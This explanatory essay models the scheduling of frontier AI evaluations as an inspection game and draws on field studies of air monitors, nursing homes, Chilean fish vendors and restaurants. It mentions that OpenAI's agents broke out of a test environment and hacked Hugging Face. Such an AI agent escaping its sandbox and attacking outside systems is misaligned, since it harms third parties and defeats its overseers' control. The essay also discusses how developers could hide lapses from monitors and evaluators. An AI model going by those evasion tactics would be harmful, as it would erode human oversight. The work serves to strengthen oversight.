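# Randomised timing of frontier AI evaluations as a game between evaluator and developer

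## Frontier AI evaluations and the basic terms of game theory

A frontier AI evaluation examines one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or the company that builds it, to find out how dangerous the model could be and how well the company keeps it under control. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run many evaluations themselves. Nonprofits and government institutes run others, and an Illinois law will add hired auditors from 2028.

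Outside evaluators usually get only a few days or weeks with an AI company's model, or with its staff and systems, so somebody has to choose when each visit happens. The date hardly matters if the company behaves the same way all year. But if the company can foresee the date and behaves better around it, the evaluators see one good week and learn little about the rest of the year. They might therefore prefer to choose dates at random. This makes scheduling a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides.

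The *evaluator* is the party that examines, and the *developer* is the company it examines. The older literature on inspections uses "inspector" and "inspectee". A *lapse* is any departure from agreed safety practice that the developer gains from and the evaluator wants to prevent or find. An example would be switching off a slow monitoring system in the week before a product launch.

### What evaluators examine, and what can change between visits

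Most outside evaluations so far have tested a model. The developer gives the evaluator access to a pre-release version through an interface, and the evaluator probes it for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these arrangements by how much of the model the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the evaluator retrain the model. The time allowed also varies, from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

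The date of a test of that kind makes little difference to the result, because a saved copy of a model behaves much the same in October as it did in March. But the developer can influence which copy it hands over and for how long.

The date of an evaluation starts to matter when the evaluator is examining the developer's own conduct. Developers now use their best models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models, often as agents that work through long tasks on their own. The risk depends on what the company lets those agents do and how closely it watches them, and an evaluator can see little of that through an interface. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore argue for placing evaluators inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar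 to an employee's.

Some of what an evaluator sees inside a company can differ between an evaluated day and an ordinary one. The developer can make the safeguards around an internal model stricter or looser, increase or reduce the share of agent activity that its monitors cover, and grant or withdraw an agent's permission to use particular tools, data or computing power. It can also put more reviewers on duty in the week of a visit, which matters because an alarm from a monitor is of little use unless somebody reviews it promptly. Staff may censor themselves while evaluators are around, or move awkward conversations to channels that the evaluators cannot read. Charnock and colleagues also mention curating documents as one way to prepare for a visit that the developer expects.

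An evaluation can give a misleading picture even when the developer acts in good faith. Internal systems change constantly as the developer brings in new models and connects them to new tools, so an honest report from March may be wrong by May. Staff also tend to tidy up before a visit. The date of a visit matters much more for some objects of evaluation than for others. A permission setting can be changed and changed back within minutes, while a gap in last winter's incident log is hard to fill convincingly.

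### How dates are set in 2026

The GovAI paper distinguishes four ways of timing intermittent reviews. An *ad hoc* review takes place when the developer and an evaluator agree that one would be useful, with no promise of another. *Periodic* reviews follow a fixed calendar, for example every three months. *Event-based* reviews follow triggers agreed in advance, such as a jump in a model's capabilities, a change in how the developer monitors its agents, or a serious incident, and the developer notifies the evaluator when one occurs. *Unannounced* reviews are randomised spot checks, where the developer knows that a visit may come within an agreed period but not when. Charnock and colleagues prefer having evaluators present continuously to any of the four, and they weigh the realism of spot checks against the cost and difficulty of organising them.

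The best-known engagements so far have been ad hoc or event-based. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. This one-off exercise was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned. METR has since used the same format at OpenAI. According to an entry dated 22 October 2026 in METR's list of its work, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misbehaving agents.

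According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had also run a wider pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. Each company had to supply access to its most capable internal models, so all four almost certainly knew the dates.

The other major engagement of the year came in response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*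 (2026), published on 26 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions left by earlier drafts. The incident determined roughly when the investigation took place, but OpenAI issued the invitation and set the period under study.

Product launches set the timing of pre-release tests. This was the case for the evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for which METR published summaries in June and September respectively. European rules work in much the same way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter of the Code of Practice* is part of a voluntary code that developers can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, roughly the large-scale dangers specific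 to the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

The European rule thus applies to models, and a developer that decides when to release a model also decides, within limits, when outsiders examine it. The code requires "appropriate" time for evaluators but doesn't define the word, as Charnock and colleagues complained in their January paper on access. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some concerned independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

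Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits of frontier AI developers' safety practices on a yearly schedule. It is the first law in the United States to do so, according to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the final law omitted it after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

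The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor each year if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the published protocols in which developers say how they manage catastrophic risk. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises. A redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. The Act requires an audit every year but lets the parties choose the date.

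It is still somewhat uncertain whether the audits will start in 2028 as written. H.R. 9925, a bill in the US Congress, would stop states from placing new duties on developers related to third-party auditing. However, Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors issued an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand. The only federal measure so far is a White House accord with the leading developers, which asks them to use independent external audits. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding.

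Stationing evaluators permanently at a developer would remove much of the problem of timing, and two developers have promised something close to this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has since promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, though Charnock and colleagues attribute an ongoing arrangement only to Anthropic. Until such teams are in place, evaluators visit temporarily, and the developer generally knows when they are coming because it has invited them or agreed to the dates. The GovAI paper's precedents for the fourth option, unannounced visits, all come from other fields: nuclear safeguards, food and drug manufacturing, and British food hygiene.

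### Spring or autumn: a game in four boxes

Game theorists call contests of this sort inspection games. They began studying them in the 1960s to address problems of arms control and disarmament, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). The models the paper solves include one of material accountancy, the stocktaking that nuclear safeguards inspectors use to look for missing material.

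Suppose an evaluator can visit a developer once a year, in spring or autumn. The developer will lapse once a year and must also choose between the two seasons. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The evaluator finds the lapse only if it visits in the same season. This is the game of matching pennies, with seasons in place of heads and tails. In matching pennies, one player wins if two hidden coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ.

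| | Developer lapses in spring | Developer lapses in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator visits in spring** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Evaluator visits in autumn** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The *players* are the parties who make choices, here the evaluator and the developer. (Treating a company with thousands of employees as one player is a simplification, and sometimes a large one.) A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that involves no randomness. Each side has only two in this game, but with more visits a pure strategy could be "go in spring, and go again in autumn if the first visit turned up nothing". A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. Each box of the table shows the evaluator's payoff first and the developer's second.

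A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player its highest possible payoff against a particular strategy of the other player. If the developer will lapse in spring, the evaluator's best response is to visit then. But if the evaluator will visit in spring, the developer's best response is to wait until autumn to lapse.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. The table has no such pair among the pure strategies, because in every box one player would rather switch. If both choose spring, the developer would rather move to autumn. Once it has moved, the evaluator would rather follow it. The developer would then rather return to spring, and the evaluator would again rather follow.

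An equilibrium appears once the players may use chance. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as tossing a coin to pick the season, and the players then compare average payoffs. Say the evaluator visits in spring with probability *p* and the developer lapses in spring with probability *q*. Weighting each box by its probability and adding up gives the evaluator an average payoff of

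(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If *p* is one half, the first bracket is zero, so the whole product is zero whatever the developer does. If *q* is one half, the evaluator's choice makes no difference either. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose by tossing a fair coin, and this game has no other equilibrium.

The two payoffs in every box add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. That is a strong assumption about evaluators and developers, because a serious accident hurts both, and both save money if there is no lapse and no visit. But it suits the narrower question of whether a visit will find a lapse that the developer has already decided on, because the evaluator wants to find the lapse and the developer wants to avoid detection.

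The *value* of a zero-sum game is the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee itself, which equals the lowest average to which the other player can hold it. An evaluator that always comes in spring can guarantee itself only −1, because a developer that knows the habit will lapse in autumn. If the evaluator comes in spring with probability *p* = 0.6, a developer that always lapses in autumn still holds it to an average of −0.2. If it chooses the season with a fair coin, it averages 0 whatever the developer does. The developer can likewise hold the evaluator's average to no more than 0 by tossing a fair coin, so the value of this game is 0.

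With pure strategies alone, the two guarantees would differ, since the evaluator could secure only −1 and the developer could not rule out the evaluator getting +1. The value also depends on how payoffs are assigned. If the evaluator gets 1 for finding the lapse and 0 for missing it, and the developer loses whatever the evaluator gains, the best strategies stay the same but the value becomes the probability that the visit finds the lapse, which is one half.

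## What makes a schedule unpredictable, and what difference it makes

The coin toss in the spring-or-autumn game protects the evaluator only as long as the developer doesn't see how the coin lands. People tend to overlook this, because they use the word "random" for several features of a schedule that can come apart:

- How the dates come about. They can follow a fixed calendar, come out of a lottery, or depend on what has happened so far, as when a bad result leads to an extra visit.
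- Whether the developer knows the rule, for example that there will be one visit a year and that every week is equally likely.
- Whether the developer knows the dates that the rule has produced this year.
- How much notice the developer gets before the evaluators arrive.

Suppose the evaluator tosses its coin on 1 January and posts the result on its website. If the developer reads that the visit will be in spring, it lapses in autumn. The evaluator then gets −1 even though the toss was fair, just as it would if it visited every spring out of habit. The evaluator can still announce that it will toss a coin, as long as it keeps the result secret, because the toss protects it even against a developer that knows the odds.

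With a published lottery, the developer knows the dates in advance, so the only benefit is that visits don't always land at the same point in a regular cycle, such as the quiet week after a product launch. This gives a fairer picture of the year if the developer doesn't react to the dates.

The harm done by advance notice depends on how long the developer would need to fix problems. If the evaluator secretly picks a random date and then gives two weeks' notice, it will learn little about anything the developer can fix in that time. Some notice is hard to avoid because evaluators working inside a company need passes and accounts, which an employee has to set up.

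In an event-based review, the developer reports the trigger, so it knows a visit is coming before the evaluator does.

### A simulation with public and secret dates

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that tries to game repeated audits. The company reports one number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports, the frequency that the EU's Digital Services Act sets for very large online platforms. The true number starts at 0.5 and drifts slightly from round to round. An auditor checks four rounds chosen at random and sees the true number in each.

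The auditor raises a flag if the report differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

where *m* is the reported number and *n* is the number of cases that the report covers. This is the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion. With *m* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000 it comes to about 0.031, so the auditor catches an overstatement of 0.05 whenever an audit falls on a round that contains one.

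The simulation ran 30 times for each of three situations:

| Does the company know the drawn dates? | What the company does | Average time until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Overstates by 0.05 in the eight unaudited rounds | Never detected |
| No | Overstates by 0.05 in every round | 1.3 rounds |
| No | Guesses four audit dates and overstates by 0.05 in the other eight rounds | 2.1 rounds |

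The auditor used a lottery in all three cases. When it kept the result secret, it caught the company in every run. Guessing helped the company very little, because the company escapes completely only if it guesses all four audit rounds, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

Secrecy mattered much less against a company that overstated all the time. With a published audit every third round, the auditor caught that company after 2.0 rounds. Secret dates are useful against a company that would otherwise plan around them. Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor that starts with two scheduled audits and, if it sees a suspicious gap, checks every round after that. This failed completely against a company that knew the two dates, because both audits found honest reports and the auditor never became suspicious.

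The simulated companies follow scripts and have no payoffs, so the simulation has no equilibrium and can't be used to predict what a company would choose to do once the dates were secret. Detection also has no consequences, so a company that overstates in every round carries on as before. All the data are synthetic, and the tests with secret dates cover only one lottery and two simple scripts.

Burnat and Davidson conclude only that the perfect escape depends on seeing the drawn dates. This follows almost from logic alone, and it would hold for an AI developer as much as for a social media platform. But the figures of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds cannot be used to predict how quickly an evaluator would catch a real developer.

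### Hiding in a small sample

The company in the simulation can also cheat by basing its report on a smaller sample, which widens the margin of error. With 100 cases instead of 1,000, the margin at *m* = 0.5 grows from 0.031 to 0.098, which is wide enough to hide an overstatement of 0.05. No timing rule solves this problem, because the auditor could check all 12 rounds and still never raise a flag.

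A minimum sample size solves it. When Burnat and Davidson set a minimum of 500 cases, the auditor flagged the small report at the first audit. A company that only just meets the minimum has a margin of about 0.044, slightly too narrow to hide 0.05. But the auditor also flags an honest company that has only 300 cases to report.

AI evaluators face the same difficulty whenever they work from samples. Say an evaluator wants to know what share of a developer's internal agent sessions ran without monitoring. If the developer hands over only 100 session logs, the evaluator may well miss a discrepancy it would have found in 1,000, even if its visit was a surprise. An agreement on spot checks should therefore specify how much evidence the developer must provide, as well as require that the date be kept secret.

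### A published calendar: air monitors in the United States

Regulators normally see how a company behaves only while they are inspecting it, so its behaviour the rest of the time is hard to measure. Laboratory experiments on inspection games avoid this problem but are less realistic. Most of the field studies below dealt with it by using a second source of information.

For air pollution, the second source was a satellite. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures particulate pollution at more than 1,200 sites, many of which run only one day in six to save money. The agency publishes the monitoring dates a year at a time. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite readings around such sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. The satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently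 come close to the legal limit, and it was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that monitor every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor was retired. This pattern is hard to explain by anything except the monitoring schedule.

Local governments seem to have played a part. The EPA judges whole counties rather than individual factories, and a county that fails faces stricter permits and can lose federal highway money. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

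The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) reported a similar problem. At sites that run one day in three, fine particulate pollution was about 9% higher on average when the monitors were off. The analysis did not point to malicious behaviour at any specific site. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily sites were off, and since those sites have no scheduled days off, the published calendar can't be the whole explanation. The Office recommended giving the calendar only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. The EPA agreed and had already acted on this when the report came out.

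This may not achieve much, because anyone who learns one date of a one-day-in-six cycle can work out all the others, and some of the agencies that still receive the calendar have a reason to avoid a bad reading. Secret, random dates would be harder to game, but according to Zou the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

The average effect of 1.6% probably understates how an AI developer would respond to a published date. A single factory has little influence on its county's reading, and cutting production is expensive, whereas a developer is wholly responsible for its own result and can tighten a monitoring setting for a week at little expense. The larger gap near the legal limit seems more likely to carry over to AI developers, because a developer close to breaching its own safety framework has the most to gain from one week of good results.

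### Unannounced but guessable: nursing homes

Keeping the dates secret isn't enough if the developer can guess them. US nursing homes get unannounced inspections about once a year, and federal rules allow at most 15 months between them. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one.

A useful measure of predictability is the *hazard rate*, the probability that an inspection happens this week given that none has happened since the last one. For nursing homes it is close to zero at first and climbs steeply after about 35 weeks. A home that has just been inspected therefore knows it is fairly safe for the next eight months, even though it doesn't know the date of its next inspection. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the same rate for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and several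 kinds of factory, and in each case the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of when the next one would come.

Nursing homes must submit daily payroll records, and Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers almost all of their residents, records deaths. The researchers could therefore follow both care and survival between inspections. They built an index of effort from staffing levels and data on physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. Effort stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then settles at a low level and rises again as the next inspection approaches.

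Residents' survival follows the same U shape. The researchers found no sign that the homes were admitting healthier people at certain times. A rise in effort of one standard deviation was associated with 5.4% lower mortality. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raised their effort sooner, which suggests that they were predicting inspections from the time elapsed rather than responding to tip-offs. For-profit homes reacted more strongly than non-profit ones.

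Effort rises quickly as the weekly risk of inspection goes from zero to modest, then more slowly as it goes from modest to high. A regulator should therefore get more effort on average from a small constant risk than from months of almost no risk followed by a period of high risk. Gandhi and colleagues estimated this gain by modelling a home that weighs the cost of effort against its next inspection result. The table compares three kinds of timing with about the same number of inspections.

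| Timing | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known week | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current practice | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same probability every week | 978 | 54.8% |

In the last column, 0% means the regulator knows only what it would know without inspections, and 100% means it knows a home's current quality exactly. Under constant risk, the regulator loses a little information because some homes go a long time without a visit. Theory alone doesn't settle whether the gain in effort outweighs this loss, but the estimates suggest that it does by a wide margin in this case. The gain equals the benefit of 10% more inspections at the current level of predictability. An earlier version, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), put the figure at 12%.

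The 92 extra lives are a prediction from a simulation, and the simulated system would break the 15-month rule. If a home faced a constant one-in-53 chance of inspection each week, about three in ten of the intervals between its inspections would last longer than 15 months. Any maximum interval makes inspections somewhat more predictable, because a home that has gone 14 months without one knows that it must come soon. A yearly audit duty like the one in Illinois would also make the timing more predictable, even if the auditor alone chose the date.

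Evidence from nursing homes is fairly convincing that "unannounced" visits can leave companies with long stretches in which they feel safe. It is a poorer guide to how AI developers would use such a stretch. Hiring and training carers takes time, and according to the model, sudden changes in effort are expensive, so homes start to prepare well in advance. The comparison is reasonable for things a developer changes slowly, such as how many people review alarms. But a developer that can switch a safeguard back on within minutes can wait until the evaluators arrive, and even a constant hazard rate would do little to prevent lapses of that kind.

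AI developers also have less of a pattern to learn from than nursing homes do. Inspectors make more than 15,000 visits to nursing homes a year, while there have been at most five embedded assessments of frontier developers so far. If evaluators start returning every few months, a pattern will soon appear.

### Fixed and changing days: fish vendors in Chile

In the nursing home and air monitor studies, researchers had to use schedules that somebody else had set. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, instead ran an experiment that randomly varied how predictable inspections were.

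Every September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish, while it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries service let the researchers design its schedule of market inspections. They divided the vendors at street markets outside Santiago into 106 groups, each of which moves together between several markets during the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a consistent weekly schedule and 44 others on a day that the researchers varied at random from week to week. The remaining 23 had no inspections under the programme. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

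Vendors were unlikely to admit to breaking the law, so the researchers sent people posing as customers to try to buy hake, in about 900 visits to stalls. During the month, hake's availability fell by 36 percentage points even in the comparison group. Relative to that group, predictable inspections reduced it by a further 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and unpredictable inspections reduced it by a further 19 points. If predictability made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two kinds of inspection only about 4% of the time.

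Nobody gave the vendors a timetable, but they seem to have worked it out from the visits. If inspections follow a regular rule, people can therefore learn to predict secret dates within weeks. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that the same vendor sold more hake in the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This part of the evidence is weaker because the inspectors chose which market to visit, partly for their own convenience.

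The vendors also learned how inspectors searched. Some moved the hake to a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen stock from August, when fishing was still legal. Inspectors fined these vendors much less often. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks. The drop in open sales therefore overstates the effect of inspections. They reduced the sale of fresh hake on open display by about 18 percentage points, but the sale of hake in any form by only 13, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

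More frequent visits didn't help either. Weekly inspections reduced hake sales by 16 points and more frequent ones by 7, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learn something from every inspection about how to get round the next one. This is plausible, but they hadn't specified their tests of it in advance. They also expect the comparison to reverse in the long run, once vendors have nothing left to learn.

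The unpredictable schedule was more expensive because inspectors had to be on call for longer. Sending consumers letters and leaflets that asked them to respect the ban was cheaper, required no scheduling, and reduced sales by about 13 points. The government later expanded that campaign.

For AI evaluators, I would take the hiding more seriously than the exact size of the gap between 6 and 19 points.

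An evaluator that uses the same methods on every visit shows the developer what it checks and what it overlooks, even if the dates are random. METR has already used the same three-week format at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison with fish vendors is limited, because the vendors faced a fine from a government inspector, while most AI developers so far have invited their evaluators and face no penalty from them. Hiding a lapse is also harder for a large company, which would have to rely on the silence of every employee who knew about it, than for a vendor who needs only a cooler.

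### A few hours' warning: restaurants in Los Angeles

Even an unpredictable inspection stops being a surprise once it has begun. Health inspectors in Los Angeles County arrive unannounced, one to three times a year. But hotels, grocery stores and food courts often house several food businesses, and inspectors commonly check more than one on the same day. By the time they reach the second business, its staff may have heard that they are in the building.

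Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used this to estimate the value of surprise. He compared each of 1,913 businesses with itself across both situations, using 9,545 inspections in all. When a business was the only one in its building inspected that day, inspectors found 7.75% more violations overall and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. The most serious violations are rare, so their increase amounts to roughly one extra for every 36 inspections.

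These figures probably understate the effect of surprise, because the first kitchen inspected on a shared day has no warning either. But Makofske had only the inspectors' findings. An inspector with four kitchens to visit in a day may look less closely at each, which would produce the same pattern even if no kitchen tidied up.

Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. If evaluators begin with one team, the others will probably know within hours, which is enough time to change a permission setting. Evaluators could reduce the problem by asking for every team's current settings and logs as soon as they arrive. They can't estimate from the Los Angeles data how much this would help, because changing software settings is much quicker than cleaning a kitchen.

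Nursing homes react to the arrival of inspectors too. Gandhi and colleagues found that staffing jumps on the day an inspection starts and stays high for about four days, while the average inspection lasts about five. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappear as soon as it is over. The resulting ratings still predict which homes are better than others, though they probably don't reflect how good any home is on an ordinary day. Evaluators might likewise be able to rank AI developers that had all prepared for an evaluation. But they would have only a handful of companies to compare, and a careless developer that prepared thoroughly could rank above a careful one that didn't prepare.

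## One evaluation or none: the simplest game and its mixed equilibrium

The inspectors in these field studies were always going to visit eventually, but an AI evaluator may decide not to go at all. An evaluation costs money and ties up scarce staff, so an evaluator that felt sure of a developer's good behaviour would rather spend its time on another company. But a developer that knew this would have less reason to behave well.

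The smallest inspection game contains only this conflict, and it has no calendar. The evaluator decides whether to evaluate in a given period, say the next three months. The developer decides whether to comply or to lapse. Neither knows the other's choice. Five numbers describe what is at stake:

- *c* is what an evaluation costs the evaluator.
- *H* is the harm to the evaluator from a lapse that it doesn't catch, including danger to the public.
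- *G* is the developer's gain from such a lapse.
- *F* is the developer's loss if the evaluator does catch it, for example through a fine, a delayed launch or damaged trust.
- *d* is the probability that an evaluation finds a lapse when there is one.

A lapse does the evaluator no harm if the evaluator catches it, which assumes that it is caught in time. The table gives average payoffs, with the evaluator's first.

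| | Developer complies | Developer lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluate** | −*c*, 0 | −*c* − (1 − *d*)*H*, (1 − *d*)*G* − *dF* |
| **Don't evaluate** | 0, 0 | −*H*, *G* |

Let *c* = 1, *H* = 10, *G* = 2 and *F* = 8, and suppose for now that evaluations never miss a lapse, so *d* = 1. If the evaluator evaluates and the developer complies, the evaluator loses 1 and finds nothing, so it would rather not evaluate. If it doesn't evaluate, the developer would rather lapse and gain 2. If the developer lapses, the evaluator would rather evaluate and lose 1 than not evaluate and lose 10. If the evaluator evaluates, the developer would rather comply than lose 8. One side wants to switch in each of the four cases, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

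### The two probabilities

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Nash's existence theorem guarantees for any game with finitely many players and pure strategies. The evaluator evaluates with probability *p* and the developer lapses with probability *q*.

A developer that complies gets 0. If it lapses, the evaluator catches it with probability *pd*, and it then loses *F*. Otherwise it gains *G*. On average, a lapse therefore brings it

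(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF* = *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*).

If this is above zero, the developer should always lapse, and if it is below zero, the developer should never lapse. It is willing to do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if the average is exactly zero, which means that

*p* = *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

The evaluator's sum is shorter. An evaluation saves it *H* if there is a lapse and the evaluation finds it, which happens with probability *qd*. The evaluation is worth *qdH* on average and costs *c*. The evaluator is willing to mix only if the two are equal, so

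*q* = *c* / (*dH*).

Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls this the payoff-equating method. Oddly, each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs. How often the evaluator runs an evaluation depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose, and how often the developer lapses depends on what evaluations cost the evaluator and are worth to it.

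| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator evaluates | 20% of periods | 40% of periods |
| Developer lapses | 10% of periods | 20% of periods |
| Developer lapses and gets away with it | 8% of periods | 16% of periods |
| Evaluator's average payoff | −1 | −2 |
| Developer's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

In both columns the evaluator catches one lapse in five, the rate at which lapsing stops being profitable. An evaluator that misses half of all lapses when it evaluates has to evaluate twice as often to catch the same share. The lapse rate also doubles, because an evaluation that is half as likely to catch a lapse is worth running only if lapses are twice as common.

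### When evaluations are too weak to deter

If *d* is small, the formula for *p* gives an impossible value. With *d* = 0.15 it gives 1.33, and a probability can't exceed 1. Rasmusen treats an impossible probability as a useful warning that the equilibrium is pure. Here the developer always lapses, because even if an evaluation is certain, a lapse gains it 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 8 = 0.5 on average. The evaluator still evaluates every time, because an evaluation costs 1 and saves 1.5. If *d* falls below 0.1, evaluations are not worth their cost even against a developer that is sure to lapse, so the evaluator never evaluates.

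Evaluations can deter only if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *F*),

which is 0.2 in this example. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, found the same threshold in a model of arms control, with the gain from an undetected violation in place of *G* and the sanction in place of *F*. Inspections in that model are free, so an inspector whose methods clear the threshold can keep inspecting, and the inspected state then has no reason to cheat. With a cost of evaluation, lapses never quite stop, because an evaluator that expected none would stop paying to look for them.

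The fish vendors in Chile who moved their hake to a cooler lowered *d*. If an AI developer can do the same, for instance by moving risky work to systems the evaluators don't know about, it may push *d* below the threshold, where even a visit in every period would not deter the developer.

Avenhaus found that if an inspection can wrongly accuse an innocent state, and the accusation harms both sides, some violations occur in equilibrium even when inspections have no other downside. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that complies can still be penalised. Suppose that *d* = 0.5 and that one in ten evaluations of a complying developer wrongly finds a lapse, with the same loss of 8 to the developer. The evaluator would then have to evaluate in about 48% of periods instead of 40%.

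### Why a higher penalty may not reduce lapses

If a new law raises the developer's loss *F* from 8 to 18, and *d* is 1, the evaluator's frequency falls from 20% to 10%. The lapse rate *q* stays at 10% because its formula does not include *F*.

If the evaluator kept evaluating in 20% of periods, the developer would now lose 2 on average from each lapse, so it would stop lapsing. Evaluations would then find nothing, and the evaluator would cut back to save their cost. If it stopped altogether, the developer would start lapsing again. The two choices are in equilibrium only if each side acts just often enough to keep the other indifferent. The evaluator must therefore evaluate 10% of the time, which is now the rate at which the developer gains nothing on average from lapsing. The developer must lapse 10% of the time, which is still the rate at which evaluations are just worth their cost.

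Neither side is better off as a result. The evaluator spends 0.1 less per period on evaluations, but the developer lapses undetected in 9% of periods instead of 8%, and the extra harm is also 0.1. A grant that paid half the evaluator's costs would halve the lapse rate, as would doubling the harm the evaluator attaches to a missed lapse.

In the inspection game, a bigger penalty does not make the inspected party more likely to comply, because the inspector reacts to the change. The economist Kirstein found the same in a model of doping tests in sport, where tougher punishment did not make athletes more likely to comply and complete deterrence was impossible. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, by contrast, an offender weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A bigger penalty makes crime less attractive in that model because the chance of getting caught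 is fixed.

A higher penalty does reduce lapses, however, if evaluations were previously too weak to deter them. With *d* = 0.15, raising *F* from 8 to 18 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, and the developer goes from lapsing in every period to lapsing in two thirds of them. The result also depends on the evaluator being free to evaluate less often. Auditors under the Illinois law can't skip a year because a company has become more careful, so Becker's reasoning applies better to them, as it does to an evaluator that can commit to publicly announced odds.

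It also matters who receives the penalty. Avenhaus modelled ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the probability of a check is the fare divided by the fine, and the share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine therefore halves both. Dodging falls because the inspector earns more from each dodger caught. AI evaluators are unlikely to keep the penalties they trigger. Illinois, for example, bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result.

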